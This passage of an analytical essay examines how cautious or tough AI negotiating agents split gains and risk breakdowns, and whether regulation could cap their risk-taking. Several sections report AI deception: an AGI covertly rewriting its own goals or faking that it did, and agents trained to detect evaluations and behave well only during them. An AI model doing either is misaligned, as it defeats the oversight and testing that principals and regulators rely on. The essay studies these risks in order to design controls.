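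Telling a model to be discreet may make it reach fewer deals. Liu gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a set of instructions from another benchmark for loyal agents. The model committed fewer breaches of duty, but its deal rate fell from 59 to 26 per cent. A software guard that blocked unauthorised agreements did nothing to prevent disclosures, because it didn't check the messages.

A higher floor limits how much the counterpart can take. The seller's agent could refuse any price below 940, for example, even though its principal would accept 900. But the agent doesn't know how much the buyer can pay. If the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between 900 and 1,000, this floor prevents 40 per cent of the sales that would have benefited both sides. The seller may still prefer it, because against a counterpart that always pushed the price down to the floor, the seller's average gain per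 negotiation would be 24 with a floor of 940 but less than 5 with a floor of 905. A floor of 950 would earn the seller the most, but it would prevent half the sales.

An agent can't be held to a 5 per cent cap on breakdowns if it must also refuse every offer below such a floor. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority. Putting the cap first weakens the agent's protection against exploitation, while putting the floor first weakens its protection against breakdown. The risk of breakdown grows when both sides become harder to pressure. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller for profit, it closed fewer deals with itself than the untrained version did, and the combined gain fell by up to 14 per cent of the amount available.

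An agent could instead remain cautious in general but ignore threats made for leverage, though it would have to tell them apart from honest warnings. A buyer who mentions a cheaper supplier may simply plan to switch, and the agent should take that into account. The warning is honest if the buyer would still leave knowing that the agent wouldn't respond, but an agent can rarely observe this.

Suppose 80 per cent of the counterparts who call an offer of 40 final are bluffing and would pay 60. An agent that ignores them all averages 48, which is better for its principal than accepting 40, but 20 per cent of these talks break down. Ignoring final offers reduces the number of threats only if counterparts know about the policy and believe it. Researchers have also proposed substitute goals, which would redirect threats instead of resisting them.

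The remaining defence is to improve the principal's alternative to a deal, which helps a cautious agent most. If a second buyer offers 920, the seller has a fallback worth 20. Under Nash's solution, this raises a risk-neutral agent's gain from 50 to 60 and the square-root agent's from 33 to 56. The square-root agent gains more because its worst outcome is no longer zero, where its utility function is steepest. When opening demands are extreme, the agent with a 5 per cent cap gets about 24 instead of 5. Breakdown also does less harm, because the seller can still sell to the second buyer.

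Finding the second buyer takes time and money, and the counterpart can look for an alternative too. If each side finds one worth 20, two risk-neutral agents return to an equal split, and both principals have paid for the search. The square-root agent still benefits, getting 47 instead of 33. But in a strike or an international crisis, the alternatives may be strike funds, stockpiles or weapons, which the other side may see as preparations for a fight.

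## Would users and developers choose tougher agents?

A principal that gets worse terms with a cautious agent can replace it with a tougher one, and so can the principal on the other side. In a simple model of this choice, each principal does better with a risk-neutral agent than with a cautious one, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both keep cautious agents than if both switch. The incentive to switch is slight in some versions of the model and very strong in others.

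### A choice between agents

Rasmusen's toughness model suits this question because talks in it can fail. If the two agents' toughness levels are x₁ and x₂ and their total is T, the first agent's share is x₁/T and the chance of breakdown is again T/12. The illustrative calculations here add an earlier step in which each principal chooses its agent's attitude to risk and both agents see the choices.

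Let each agent's utility be its share raised to a power, b₁ for the first agent and b₂ for the second. A power of 1 makes an agent risk-neutral, and a power of 1/2 gives the square-root agent. A breakdown is worth nothing to either. The first agent then chooses x₁ to maximise

(1 − T/12) × (x₁/T)^b₁.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

b₁ × x₂/(x₁T) = 1/(12 − T).

The left side is the proportional benefit of a little more toughness, which comes from a larger share. The right side is the proportional cost, which comes from more breakdowns. The second agent's condition is the same with the labels swapped:

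b₂ × x₁/(x₂T) = 1/(12 − T).

Both left sides equal the same quantity, so b₁x₂/x₁ = b₂x₁/x₂, and therefore

x₁/x₂ = √(b₁/b₂).

Multiplying the two conditions together gives b₁b₂/T² = 1/(12 − T)². If g stands for √(b₁b₂), this means that T/(12 − T) = g. The chance of breakdown, p, is T/12, so T/(12 − T) is the same as p/(1 − p), and

p = g/(1 + g).

Talks between two risk-neutral agents (g = 1) fail half the time, as in Rasmusen's original example. Talks between two square-root agents (g = 1/2) fail a third of the time. If only one agent is cautious, 41 per cent of talks fail. The table shows the average money each principal gets out of a total gain of 100, with the first principal's figure first.

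| | Second agent risk-neutral | Second agent square-root |
|---|---|---|
| First agent risk-neutral | 25 and 25 | 34.3 and 24.3 |
| First agent square-root | 24.3 and 34.3 | 33.3 and 33.3 |

If the other principal uses a risk-neutral agent, the first principal gets 25 with a risk-neutral agent and 24.3 with a cautious one. If the other principal uses a cautious agent, the first gets 34.3 with a risk-neutral agent and 33.3 with a cautious one. The first principal should therefore choose a risk-neutral agent in both cases, and so should the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 25 each when two cautious agents would have gotten them 33.3 each.

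Here, a principal gains at most one unit in 100 by switching to a tougher agent, while the other principal loses about nine. A developer with other reasons to prefer cautious agents might well decide against the switch. The incentive is much stronger under Nash's solution, where replacing an agent that has square-root utility with a risk-neutral one raises the principal's share from 33 to 50 against a risk-neutral counterpart.

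### Does the race stop at risk neutrality?

In this version of the model it does, even if principals can choose agents that enjoy risk. Write a for √b₁ and c for √b₂. The first agent's share is a/(a + c), and the talks succeed with probability 1/(1 + ac), so its principal's average, as a fraction of the gain, is

a/[(a + c)(1 + ac)].

The proportional change in this average as a rises is c/[a(a + c)] − c/(1 + ac). It is positive when 1 + ac is greater than a² + ac, that is, when a is below 1, and negative when a is above 1. The other agent's caution, c, does not affect this condition because ac cancels from both sides, so b = 1 is the best choice against any opponent. An agent with b = 2 would get 24.3 against a risk-neutral one, because 59 per cent of the talks would fail.

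That result depends on the breakdown formula. In a second example, Rasmusen sets the chance of breakdown at T^k/(12k), which lets risk-neutral players reach a deal more often. With k = 2, two risk-neutral agents fail only a third of the time. Repeating the derivation with this formula shows that the principal's best agent has b = k, so with k = 2 the principal should choose an agent that likes risk. The table above still applies if a risk-neutral agent replaces the cautious one and an agent with b = 2 replaces the risk-neutral one. If both principals choose their best agent, half of all talks again fail, whatever the value of k. Principals would then settle on risk-neutral agents only if nobody offers agents that like risk, or if the counterpart can't see which kind it faces.

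The temptation to choose a tougher agent also depends on the form of the caution. Rasmusen also calculates toughness levels for CARA agents, and his figures imply a much weaker temptation at modest stakes. When two CARA agents with an α of 0.01 bargain over a gain of $200, each principal averages 31.6 per cent of the gain. If one principal switched to a risk-neutral agent, it would average 31.2 per cent. Switching to a slightly less cautious CARA agent would raise its average, but by less than 0.02 per cent of the gain.

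When a tougher opponent pushes a CARA agent's share down to a small sum, the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral and resists more than a square-root agent would. This protection disappears when even a tiny share is a large sum. Switching to a risk-neutral agent raises the principal's average share of the gain from 48 to 50 per cent when $1,000 is at stake, but from 50 to more than 99 per cent when $1 million is at stake. Two principals could use mildly cautious agents for years of small purchases and then abandon them in their first large dispute.

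### When a breakdown hurts the principal

These figures assume that a breakdown costs a principal only the deal. Suppose the first principal also suffers a real loss of K, measured as a fraction of the gain, and faces a risk-neutral agent. Its average is now

a/(1 + a)² − K × a/(1 + a),

which is highest when a = (1 − K)/(1 + K). The best agent therefore has

b = [(1 − K)/(1 + K)]².

With a K of 0.2, b is about 0.44, which makes the agent slightly more cautious than the square-root agent. It earns its principal an average of 16 out of 100, compared with 15 for an agent that ignores the loss, and lowers the breakdown rate from 50 to 40 per cent. The principal would therefore choose some aversion without a rule requiring it.

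An agent that counted the loss but was otherwise risk-neutral would average 15.7. The extra caution helps because the counterpart can see it and presses slightly less hard. If both principals stand to lose 20, each should choose a b of about 0.56. Breakdowns then fall to 36 per cent and each principal averages 25, compared with 15 if both use agents that ignore the loss.

A loss that falls on outsiders has no such effect, because neither principal's average payoff includes it. Suppose a firm's customers lose 20 if there is a strike. In the basic model, the firm and the union still do best with risk-neutral agents, and the customers lose 10 on average. With two square-root agents, the customers would lose less than 7 on average.

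Toughness does less harm when players have repeated chances to agree. In Rasmusen's version with unlimited rounds, a breakdown only delays the deal. Risk-neutral players who discount the gain by 5 per cent a round become so tough that about 82 per cent of rounds fail, yet each still averages 41. Adding parties makes toughness more harmful. When three risk-neutral players bargain over one gain in the basic model, two-thirds of talks fail, because most of the gain each player puts at risk would go to the others.

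### Choosing an agent unlike oneself

Economists have studied the choice of a tough representative, which they call strategic delegation, for decades. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes two ways an agent can strengthen its principal's bargaining position. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visible to the other side and hard to change, as when a board authorises a buyer to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The principal can also use an agent with incentives of its own. For example, a motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

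The first method is harder with AI than it looks, because a user who can change an agent's settings in a few seconds hasn't committed to anything. A counterpart that knows this can hold out until the user changes them, so a tough setting would have to be locked for the length of the talks. But locking can also prevent a deal. In Schelling's example of two parties who bargain by letter, each may sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives, and if the offers are incompatible, there is no sale.

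Researchers have also studied what attitude to risk bargainers would declare if a rule such as Nash's solution then divided the gain. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, recounts that Kannai (1977) and Crawford and Varian (1979) found that, under Nash's solution, each party does best to declare the least concave utility function it can, whatever the other declares. If the parties are dividing a single good and must claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, both claim to be risk-neutral and each gets half.

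This race is harmless because two equally cautious parties would also have divided the good equally, and talks never fail in Nash's theory. In the toughness model, by contrast, a prisoner's dilemma arises because tougher agents destroy part of the gain.

Real contracts cover several things at once, such as price, delivery and warranty, so a party can misstate what it wants as well as how cautious it is. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that such distortion can still lead to a sensible outcome. Any allocation the parties could reach by starting with half of everything each and trading at market prices, given their true preferences, is also an equilibrium when both misstate them. Kıbrıs warns, however, that other equilibria can miss gains that both sides would have wanted.

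Seeming bold also doesn't always help a bargainer. In Osborne's war of attrition, where bargainers choose between two opening demands, no equilibrium neatly separates the bold from the cautious, because bold bargainers can gain by pretending to be more cautious than they are.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, studies a case in which choosing agents does damage. Two nations each divide their resources between a good that only they enjoy, such as health care, and one that benefits both, such as cuts in carbon emissions. Without an agreement, each ignores the benefit to the other and puts too little into the shared good. Each nation's decisive voter appoints a citizen to negotiate and can pick someone whose tastes differ from her own.

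The result depends on who decides what happens after a breakdown. If the agents must report back and let the principals decide, both nations do better than with no negotiations, though at least one does worse than if the principals had negotiated in person. If the agents decide, each principal appoints someone who cares less about the shared good than she does. The other side then accepts a worse deal, because such an agent would cut its nation's contribution after a breakdown. When both principals do this, the agreement may leave both worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

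Segendorff's tough agents also have more concave utility functions than their principals. Their bargaining strength comes from wanting the shared good less, so a rule that only required agents to be risk-averse wouldn't have excluded them. His comparison also suggests requiring AI agents to hand the matter back to their principals when talks fail. A principal has more reason to make an agent extreme if the agent can instead cancel other orders or file a lawsuit.

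### If the counterpart can't see the agent

An agent's toughness affects how the other side behaves only if the other side knows about it. According to Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), Katz formalised this point in 1991. He showed that when outsiders cannot observe an agent's contract, the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the principals had negotiated themselves.

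In the toughness model, this means a principal with a hidden agent should want one that maximises the principal's own average. That agent is risk-neutral whatever the value of k, so secrecy removes the reason to choose an agent that likes risk. With k at 2, the breakdown rate would stay at a third instead of rising to a half. But secrecy doesn't make caution advantageous. In the basic model, a hidden square-root agent averages 23.5 against a risk-neutral one, less than the 24.3 it gets when the counterpart can see its caution and ease off. Under secrecy, a principal with a loss of its own also chooses a less cautious agent, with b at 0.69 instead of 0.44 when K is 0.2.

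Koçkesen and Ok argue that hidden instructions can still help a principal if the other side sees that it has hired an agent. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who negotiates in person accepts the $1. It could instead hire an agent whose contract rewards refusing the low offer and accepting the high one. The proposer can't read the contract, but should make the high offer if it thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the contract is of this kind.

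Koçkesen and Ok think the counterpart should believe that the agent would refuse $1, because nobody would pay for an agent just to accept the $1 they could get without one. They assume that hiring an agent is expensive and deliberate. That fits a lawyer better than an AI agent, which may cost a few cents and which most people would use to save time. The counterpart could infer more if the user had paid extra for an agent sold as a tough negotiator.

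A principal can also benefit from an agent that is merely hard to predict. Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, analyse a negotiator who receives a single final offer and appoints a delegate with unknown preferences, no tougher on average than the negotiator. Suppose a seller would accept any gain of at least 30 out of 100. A buyer that knows this offers 30. If the seller's agent is equally likely to insist on 10 or on 50, the buyer offers 50 and keeps 50 for certain, because offering 10 would let it keep 90 only half the time, an average of 45.

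Talks always succeed in this example and in Lamprecht and Thum's model, although the parties in that model agree on too little of the shared good. In an earlier model by Konrad and Thum, with a fixed gain to divide, talks may fail in some equilibria when both sides use such delegates. A developer might therefore see little commercial reason to make an agent's breakdown tolerance consistent.

### Users and developers may want different things

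A user chooses one agent, whereas a developer sets the disposition of thousands of agents that often meet each other. Suppose a developer has 30 per cent of the market, its agents meet each developer's agents in proportion to that developer's market share, and all rival agents are risk-neutral. If the developer makes every copy risk-averse by giving it square-root utility, its users average 27.0 in the basic toughness model. If it makes every copy risk-neutral, its users average 25. In this example, risk aversion is better for the developer's users as a group when its market share exceeds about 8 per cent.

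The rivals' users do even better, at 27.8, because they bargain against cautious agents without using one themselves. Each user therefore has a reason to switch to a rival, and as users switch, the developer loses the market share that made caution worthwhile. Users would first have to notice a difference of less than one unit in 100. That is hard to see in a few purchases but easy to see for a company with thousands of supplier contracts.

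Evolutionary models, in which types that earn more become more common, describe this kind of competition, but their results differ. In one game in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), both sides make demands, and toughness survives and can waste almost the whole gain. In another, one side makes a final offer, and selection eliminates responders committed to rejecting low offers unless the proposer can see the commitment. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, identify a class of bargaining procedures under which the population settles on moderate toughness. In a model of international conflict, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) find that irrational toughness wins better bargains but causes more wasteful conflict.

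Agents that can recognise each other might escape the trap. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how newcomers can invade any population whose strategy is wasteful by copying that strategy against outsiders and cooperating among themselves. The developer with 30 per cent of the market could make its agents cautious with their own copies and risk-neutral with everyone else. Its users would then average 27.5, compared with 25 for its rivals' users. But a rival agent that passed as a copy would get 34.3 in those talks, so the recognition has to be hard to fake. More complicated strategies are also harder to learn and carry out.

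There is little direct evidence of which way the market is moving. In tests with small gambles, newer language models are mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones, but nothing shows that bargaining pressure caused this.

### Would an agent shed the trait itself?

An agent that can alter its own goals might do so before its principal replaces it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that bargaining gives an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better, a motive to change its utility function. It would do so if it expected a better result by the standards of the old one. Normally this requires that the AGI cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its goals.

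In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find anything below 80 per cent unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. They add that an agent would do better still if it could convince others that it had changed its preferences in this way without really doing so, so others will look for proof.

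In the Forethought paper, Thornley and MacAskill defend the stability of CARA on other grounds. Besides their point about repeated gambles, they note that a CARA agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with the usual money pumps (sequences of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss). These arguments show that the preferences are coherent, but not whether other agents would offer better terms to an AI with different preferences.

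A cautious agent may gain little, by its own standards, from becoming tougher. In the basic toughness model, a square-root agent facing a risk-neutral opponent has an expected utility of 0.377. Becoming risk-neutral would lower this to 0.354, because the extra breakdowns would reduce its expected utility more than the larger share would raise it. The agent would do best by becoming even more cautious, with a b of 1/4, which would raise its expected utility to 0.385.

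Under Nash's solution, the agent has the opposite incentive, because being bolder gets it a larger share at no risk. Even then, a CARA agent has less reason to become bolder as the stakes rise. With an α of 0.01 and $100 at stake, becoming risk-neutral would raise its gain from $44 to $50, and it would accept a 9 per cent risk of ending with nothing in order to change. With $1 million at stake, its gain would rise from $921 to $500,000, but it would accept a risk of only about one in 10,000, because its utility at $921 is already so close to the maximum. A modest chance that its developer would catch it and stop its pay should be enough to deter it.

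The agent's own judgement matters less if competition decides which agents survive. Miller and colleagues expect that AGIs struggling for scarce resources would replace almost all their original goals with ones that influence rivals, because any AGI that refused would die out. They think the AGIs might instead agree to limit such changes, but that each would fear the others were secretly breaking the agreement.

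## Could a limit imposed on every agent stop the race?

A common limit would resolve the prisoner's dilemma in the toughness model if someone enforced it. Agents sold to companies and consumers are easier to check than Miller and colleagues' AGIs, since a regulator or marketplace can demand access to them. Enforcement would also have to cover what principals tell their agents, because a principal can undo the limit's effect without breaking it by falsely telling its agent that there is another buyer.

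### The argument for a common limit

If two equal parties become equally averse to breakdown, neither loses share to the other. Nash's solution gives this result because it treats identical parties identically. Rasmusen proves the same for his toughness model, for any concave utility function that both players have. In his example with constant absolute risk aversion, the split stays at 50–50 when both players' risk aversion rises 500-fold.

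Common caution also prevents breakdowns. In the same example, each player's toughness falls from 3.00 to 1.10, which cuts the breakdown rate from 50 to 18 per cent. The version of the model in which an agent's utility is its share raised to a power b gives a simple formula. If both agents have the same b, the chance of breakdown is

p = b/(1 + b),

and each principal averages 1/[2(1 + b)] of the gain. With a b of 0.1, only 9 per cent of talks fail and each side averages 45.5 out of 100, compared with 50 per cent and 25 for risk-neutral agents. An agent this cautious would tolerate a breakdown risk of about 4 per cent in the earlier sale, where the offer was 40 and the demand 60. These figures and those below are illustrative, and assume that each agent can see how cautious the other is.

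A law would only need to set a ceiling on b. A principal's average rises with its own agent's b up to 1, so both principals would choose agents at the ceiling.

The argument's last premise, that no principal can gain by breaking the limit if others detect it, holds only if someone punishes the breach. If both sides have a b of 0.1 and one principal switches to a risk-neutral agent, that principal's average rises from 45.5 to 57.7, even though the other agent can see the switch. For a principal with 1,000 negotiations a year, each over a gain of 100, breaking the limit brings in about 12,300 a year. If an annual audit catches half of all offenders, the fine has to be more than about 24,500 to deter this.

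### When some agents are exempt

A stricter ceiling prevents more breakdowns but leaves the agents that obey it more exposed to those that don't. The table gives each principal's average out of 100. The last column shows the share of an agent's counterparts that must also comply for that agent to average more than the 25 it would get with no limit.

| Ceiling on b | Breakdowns if both comply | Average if both comply | Complier against a risk-neutral agent | Risk-neutral agent against a complier | Compliance needed |
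|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 | 24.3 | 34.3 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 40.0 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 45.5 | 18.3 | 57.7 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 49.5 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 41% |

An agent that complies with a ceiling of 0.1 is better off once about a quarter of its counterparts also comply. But at that level of compliance, agents that don't comply gain more, averaging 33 compared with 25 for those that do, so members would probably leave a voluntary code.

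The best ceiling for agents that comply falls as more counterparts comply, from about 0.33 when a quarter do to 0.12 when half do and 0.03 when three-quarters do. A regulator that expected coverage to grow could start with a mild limit and tighten it.

The limit could also apply only when both agents are covered, much as a developer could make its agents cautious only with their own copies. Covered agents would then be risk-neutral towards outsiders and average 25 against them, the same as outsiders get from each other. They would average 45.5 against one another, so agents would gain by joining from the start. Membership would again have to be hard to fake, since an outsider that passed as a member would get 57.7 against members. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, list standards for agent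 identity among the gaps that still need work.

They also distinguish settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A common limit looks most practical under agreed rules, for example in a marketplace that can expel an agent for breaking them. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, the available controls are largely beyond any one organisation's reach.

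Human negotiators and foreign agents would be the most obvious gaps in a national law. European regulators have already had to decide similar questions for algorithmic trading, in which a program sets at least one feature of an order, such as its price or timing. The EU securities regulator's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) explains that such an order still counts as algorithmic if a trader has to approve it. When a European firm uses an algorithm from a non-EU company that isn't authorised in the EU, the European firm alone is responsible for compliance.

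A law on negotiators could copy both rules. It would cover an agent that drafts offers for a person to approve, and hold a domestic firm responsible for a foreign agent it uses. It would still not cover a foreign counterpart's agent that no domestic firm uses, or a person who negotiates without an agent. The mandatory European controls don't apply to non-algorithmic trading either, although ESMA expects firms to guard against mistaken orders there too. If a limit on AI agents greatly reduced principals' share, they could send people to negotiate the largest deals, which are often the ones where a breakdown does the most harm.

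### Which design could auditors enforce?

A breakdown cap is easy to write into a law, but an agent can gain a great deal by exceeding it slightly. In the earlier calculation with extreme opening demands, an agent with a 6 per cent cap took about 95 of the 100 from one with a 5 per cent cap. With concave utility, an agent gains much less by exceeding the limit by the same proportion. If the ceiling on b is 0.1 and one agent has a b of 0.12, it gets only 54.5 under Nash's solution against an agent at the ceiling. In the toughness model, its principal's average rises from 45.5 to 47.1.

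An agent that secretly cuts its disagreement penalty can gain a little or a lot, depending on the size of the required penalty. If both agents should have a penalty of half the gain and one secretly uses 0.4 times the gain, Nash's solution gives that agent 55% of the gain. If the required penalty is 4.5 times the gain and the agent again cuts it by a fifth, it gets 95%.

An auditor can read the cap, at least when it sits in a program outside the model. But the program compares the cap with an estimate of the breakdown risk, so a firm could obey a 5 per cent cap and still accept a 10 per cent risk by using an estimator that gives half the true figure. Regulators could require everyone to use the same estimator. If that also gave half the true risk, there would be more breakdowns than intended, but neither side would gain an advantage from the error. Counterparts could still study the shared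 estimator and learn which messages raise its estimate.

An agent's utility function is harder to inspect. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose that accredited evaluators estimate it from the agent's choices in economic games. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The evaluators would need access to the agent but not to its code or weights. They would vary the payoffs and wording to see whether its preferences are stable, then test whether the estimates predict its behaviour in new settings.

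A developer might train an agent to recognise the tests and behave well only during them. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing each test from a very large set of variations. They also suggest treating any attempt to detect a test the way regulators treat defeat devices, which cut a car's emissions only during inspections.

Their certificates would cover one combination of model, system prompt, tools and area of use, and would lapse when any of these changed. That would be awkward for an AI negotiator, because users often give it new instructions. A certified agent might have to restrict users to settings that the evaluators had tested.

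The method also requires an agent with a reasonably stable utility function. In an earlier experiment by the same group, OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in payoffs, so a utility function fitted to its choices would have been little help in predicting how it would bargain. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples also gave GPT-4o more coherent preferences. But if a few hundred examples can instil an attitude to risk, a similar number might remove it after the agent was certified.

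Records of real negotiations could supplement these tests. Suppose an auditor knows that 9 per cent of talks between compliant agents fail, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of accusing an innocent firm. Talks between a risk-neutral agent and compliant ones fail 24 per cent of the time, so the auditor would need about 40 comparable negotiations to have an 80 per cent chance of catching the risk-neutral agent. Catching an agent with a b of 0.12 as reliably would take more than 8,000. Auditors could therefore easily find flagrant violations in markets with many similar deals, but not small ones.

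A strict limit on concave utility would also distort choices that have nothing to do with breakdown. An agent with a b of 0.1 would prefer a certain 10 cents to an even chance of $100. A rule could avoid this by having the agent use the tenth power of its chance of success, where the earlier agent used the square. In the toughness model, this produces exactly the same bargaining behaviour. The agent would apply the adjustment only to the risk of breakdown, so an auditor would need to test only how it treats that risk.

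### Real and invented alternatives

The argument for a common limit assumes that the parties are equal. If one side has a better alternative to a deal, the same limit on both agents favours that side. Even without a limit, the weaker side is more likely to accept any given offer, as Powell (1996) points out for bargaining in which either side can try to impose a settlement.

Suppose the two sides divide 100, and one has an alternative worth 20 if the talks fail. The table shows the toughness model's results if both agents count all the money they end up with, including any from the alternative.

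| Ceiling on b | Breakdowns | Average with the alternative | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (both risk-neutral) | 56% | 35.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 42.9 | 22.3 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 62.1 | 20.2 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 83.9 | 10.0 |

The limit prevents breakdowns in every row, but with a ceiling of 0.1 almost all of the benefit goes to the stronger party. With a ceiling of 0.01, the weaker party gets about half of what it would get without a limit. An extremely cautious agent treats ending with nothing as a disaster, and only the weaker party faces that outcome. A workforce without savings would have good reason to oppose such a strict limit in its pay talks.

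A fairer rule would make each agent measure its gains from its own disagreement payoff. The two sides would then divide the remaining 80 on equal terms. With a ceiling of 0.1, each would gain an average of 36.4 from the talks, and the stronger party would also keep its 20. But an auditor would need to know what each side's alternative was worth, which negotiators usually keep secret.

Principals could also evade the limit by inventing alternatives to a deal. Suppose two equal parties have agents that obey a ceiling of 0.1 and evaluate outcomes by the total money they end up with. One principal falsely tells its agent that another buyer is waiting with an offer worth 20. The agent becomes less averse to breakdown and presses harder, raising its principal's average from 45.5 to 57.6. This is almost exactly what the principal would get from a prohibited risk-neutral agent, although its agent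 still has the permitted utility function.

If both principals do this, 53 per cent of talks fail and each principal averages 23, slightly less than with no limit. A limit on attitudes to risk therefore does little good unless someone also checks the facts an agent relies on. Measuring gains from the disagreement payoff would reduce the damage, but one principal could still raise its average from 45.5 to 54.5 by inventing an alternative worth 20.

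An auditor could ask for evidence, such as the other buyer's written offer. That seems feasible for a large contract but not for thousands of small purchases, where a principal may have only a rough idea of its next-best option.

### Higher demands and earlier commitments

Another worry is that agents will demand more once breakdowns become less common. Rasmusen's version of the model with unlimited rounds gives this some support, because nearly every round fails when bargainers lose almost nothing by waiting.

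A common limit on b makes agents less tough because they respond more strongly to the same risk. A ceiling of 0.1 lowers each agent's toughness from 3 to about 0.5. Demands would be more likely to rise if regulators made breakdowns less damaging, for instance by guaranteeing the parties another attempt.

Commitments made before the talks are harder to deal with. A limit that made every agent cautious would make bluffs more effective and give principals more reason to compete to commit first. If a principal with a compliant agent announced that it would never accept less than 80, a counterpart with a b of 0.1 that hoped for 60 would give in if it thought the commitment was at least 10 per cent likely to be real. A risk-neutral counterpart would give in only if it thought the likelihood was at least 67 per cent.

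A law could forbid the agents it covers from carrying out irrevocable instructions. But many commitments are ordinary business decisions, such as a board's approval of a maximum price or a retailer's policy of never bargaining. Banning all of them would interfere with far more than AI negotiation, while allowing them would leave a loophole open mainly to large organisations with a reputation to protect.

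### Limits on automated trading

Financial regulators already impose market-wide limits on automated systems. The main American example is the Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out and explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks on the way.

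In an example from the SEC, a faulty algorithm that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place $720 million of orders in the two minutes it might take someone to notice. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes, before the orders reach the market. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

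Part of the SEC's reasoning resembles the case for a common breakdown limit. Small brokers complained that the rule would take away a speed advantage they needed to compete with larger firms. The SEC accepted that the rule might hurt them, but replied that it would bar brokers of every size from offering unchecked access. It also argued that uniform standards would give firms less opportunity to seek out the weakest rules.

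The EU's controls are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and must assess their own compliance every year.

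A firm can get around an order limit by splitting a large order into many small ones, each within the limit. In non-binding guidance, ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the original order and the running total as well as to each piece. A breakdown cap applied to each refusal would have the same loophole, which a cap on the whole negotiation would close.

Even with clear rules, compliance is uneven. In *Market Access Rule*, the US brokerage regulator FINRA lists faults it has found. Some firms set their limits at unreasonable levels or couldn't document why they had chosen them. Others exempted certain types of order from their checks, or relied on a supplier's software without understanding how it worked. A joint review by European regulators in 2024 found that most firms had the controls, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

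These precedents show that regulators can require every firm in a market to put automatic checks between an algorithm and its counterparts. They are much weaker evidence that a breakdown limit would work. Both sets of rules let firms choose their own thresholds, within reason. This works well enough because a runaway algorithm can bankrupt the firm that owns it, so firms have their own reasons to be careful. But a principal that tightened its agent's breakdown limit would mostly help its counterpart, so principals free to choose would pick the loosest limit available. A regulator would therefore have to set the limit itself, for negotiations that range from office supplies to pay disputes.

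Brokers and exchanges can also enforce trading rules, because orders pass through them. Two companies whose agents negotiate by email have no such intermediary. A firm also knows the value of an order before sending it, but it can only estimate the risk that a refusal will cause a breakdown.

Blocking an action also has different consequences in trading and negotiation. When a control stops an order, usually no trade takes place. When it stops an agent from refusing an offer, the agent must accept a binding deal or leave the offer unanswered, which can also end the talks. European firms can override a block in exceptional circumstances if their risk managers check the order and a designated person authorises it. A negotiator would need a similar procedure, but if principals could use it whenever the stakes were high, the limit would have little effect.

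### The legal position in late 2026

None of the laws, standards and proposals discussed here limits how much breakdown risk a negotiating agent may run, but such a limit may exist in another jurisdiction's law or in another technical standard for AI agents.

The American and European trading rules cover orders on financial markets, not negotiations over contracts or wages. The EU's broader AI Act places strict obligations on uses it classes as high-risk. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading with AI isn't currently one of them, although the list is subject to annual review. The Act can also require disclosure when an AI system deals directly with people, but disclosure doesn't restrict how hard the system bargains.

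Reid and colleagues identify risks that no single organisation can control, but don't make policy recommendations. Chen and colleagues' proposal comes closest to a limit on every agent, because their games could measure an agent's attitude to breakdown and a regulator could make certification compulsory. They suggest standards for agents that set prices, allocate benefits or act as trustees, and leave the choice of standards to public debate. They don't propose a ceiling on the risks an agent may take in bargaining.

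## Can breakdown losses be cut without giving up share?

Breakdown losses can be cut without giving up share if both sides keep their agents' demands unchanged and agree on a less destructive outcome if talks fail. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies the agents started with. The principal then avoids the smaller share that a cautious agent would get. But most versions need the counterpart's consent, and each side has to trust the other not to demand more once failure would do less damage.

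### Failing at a lower cost

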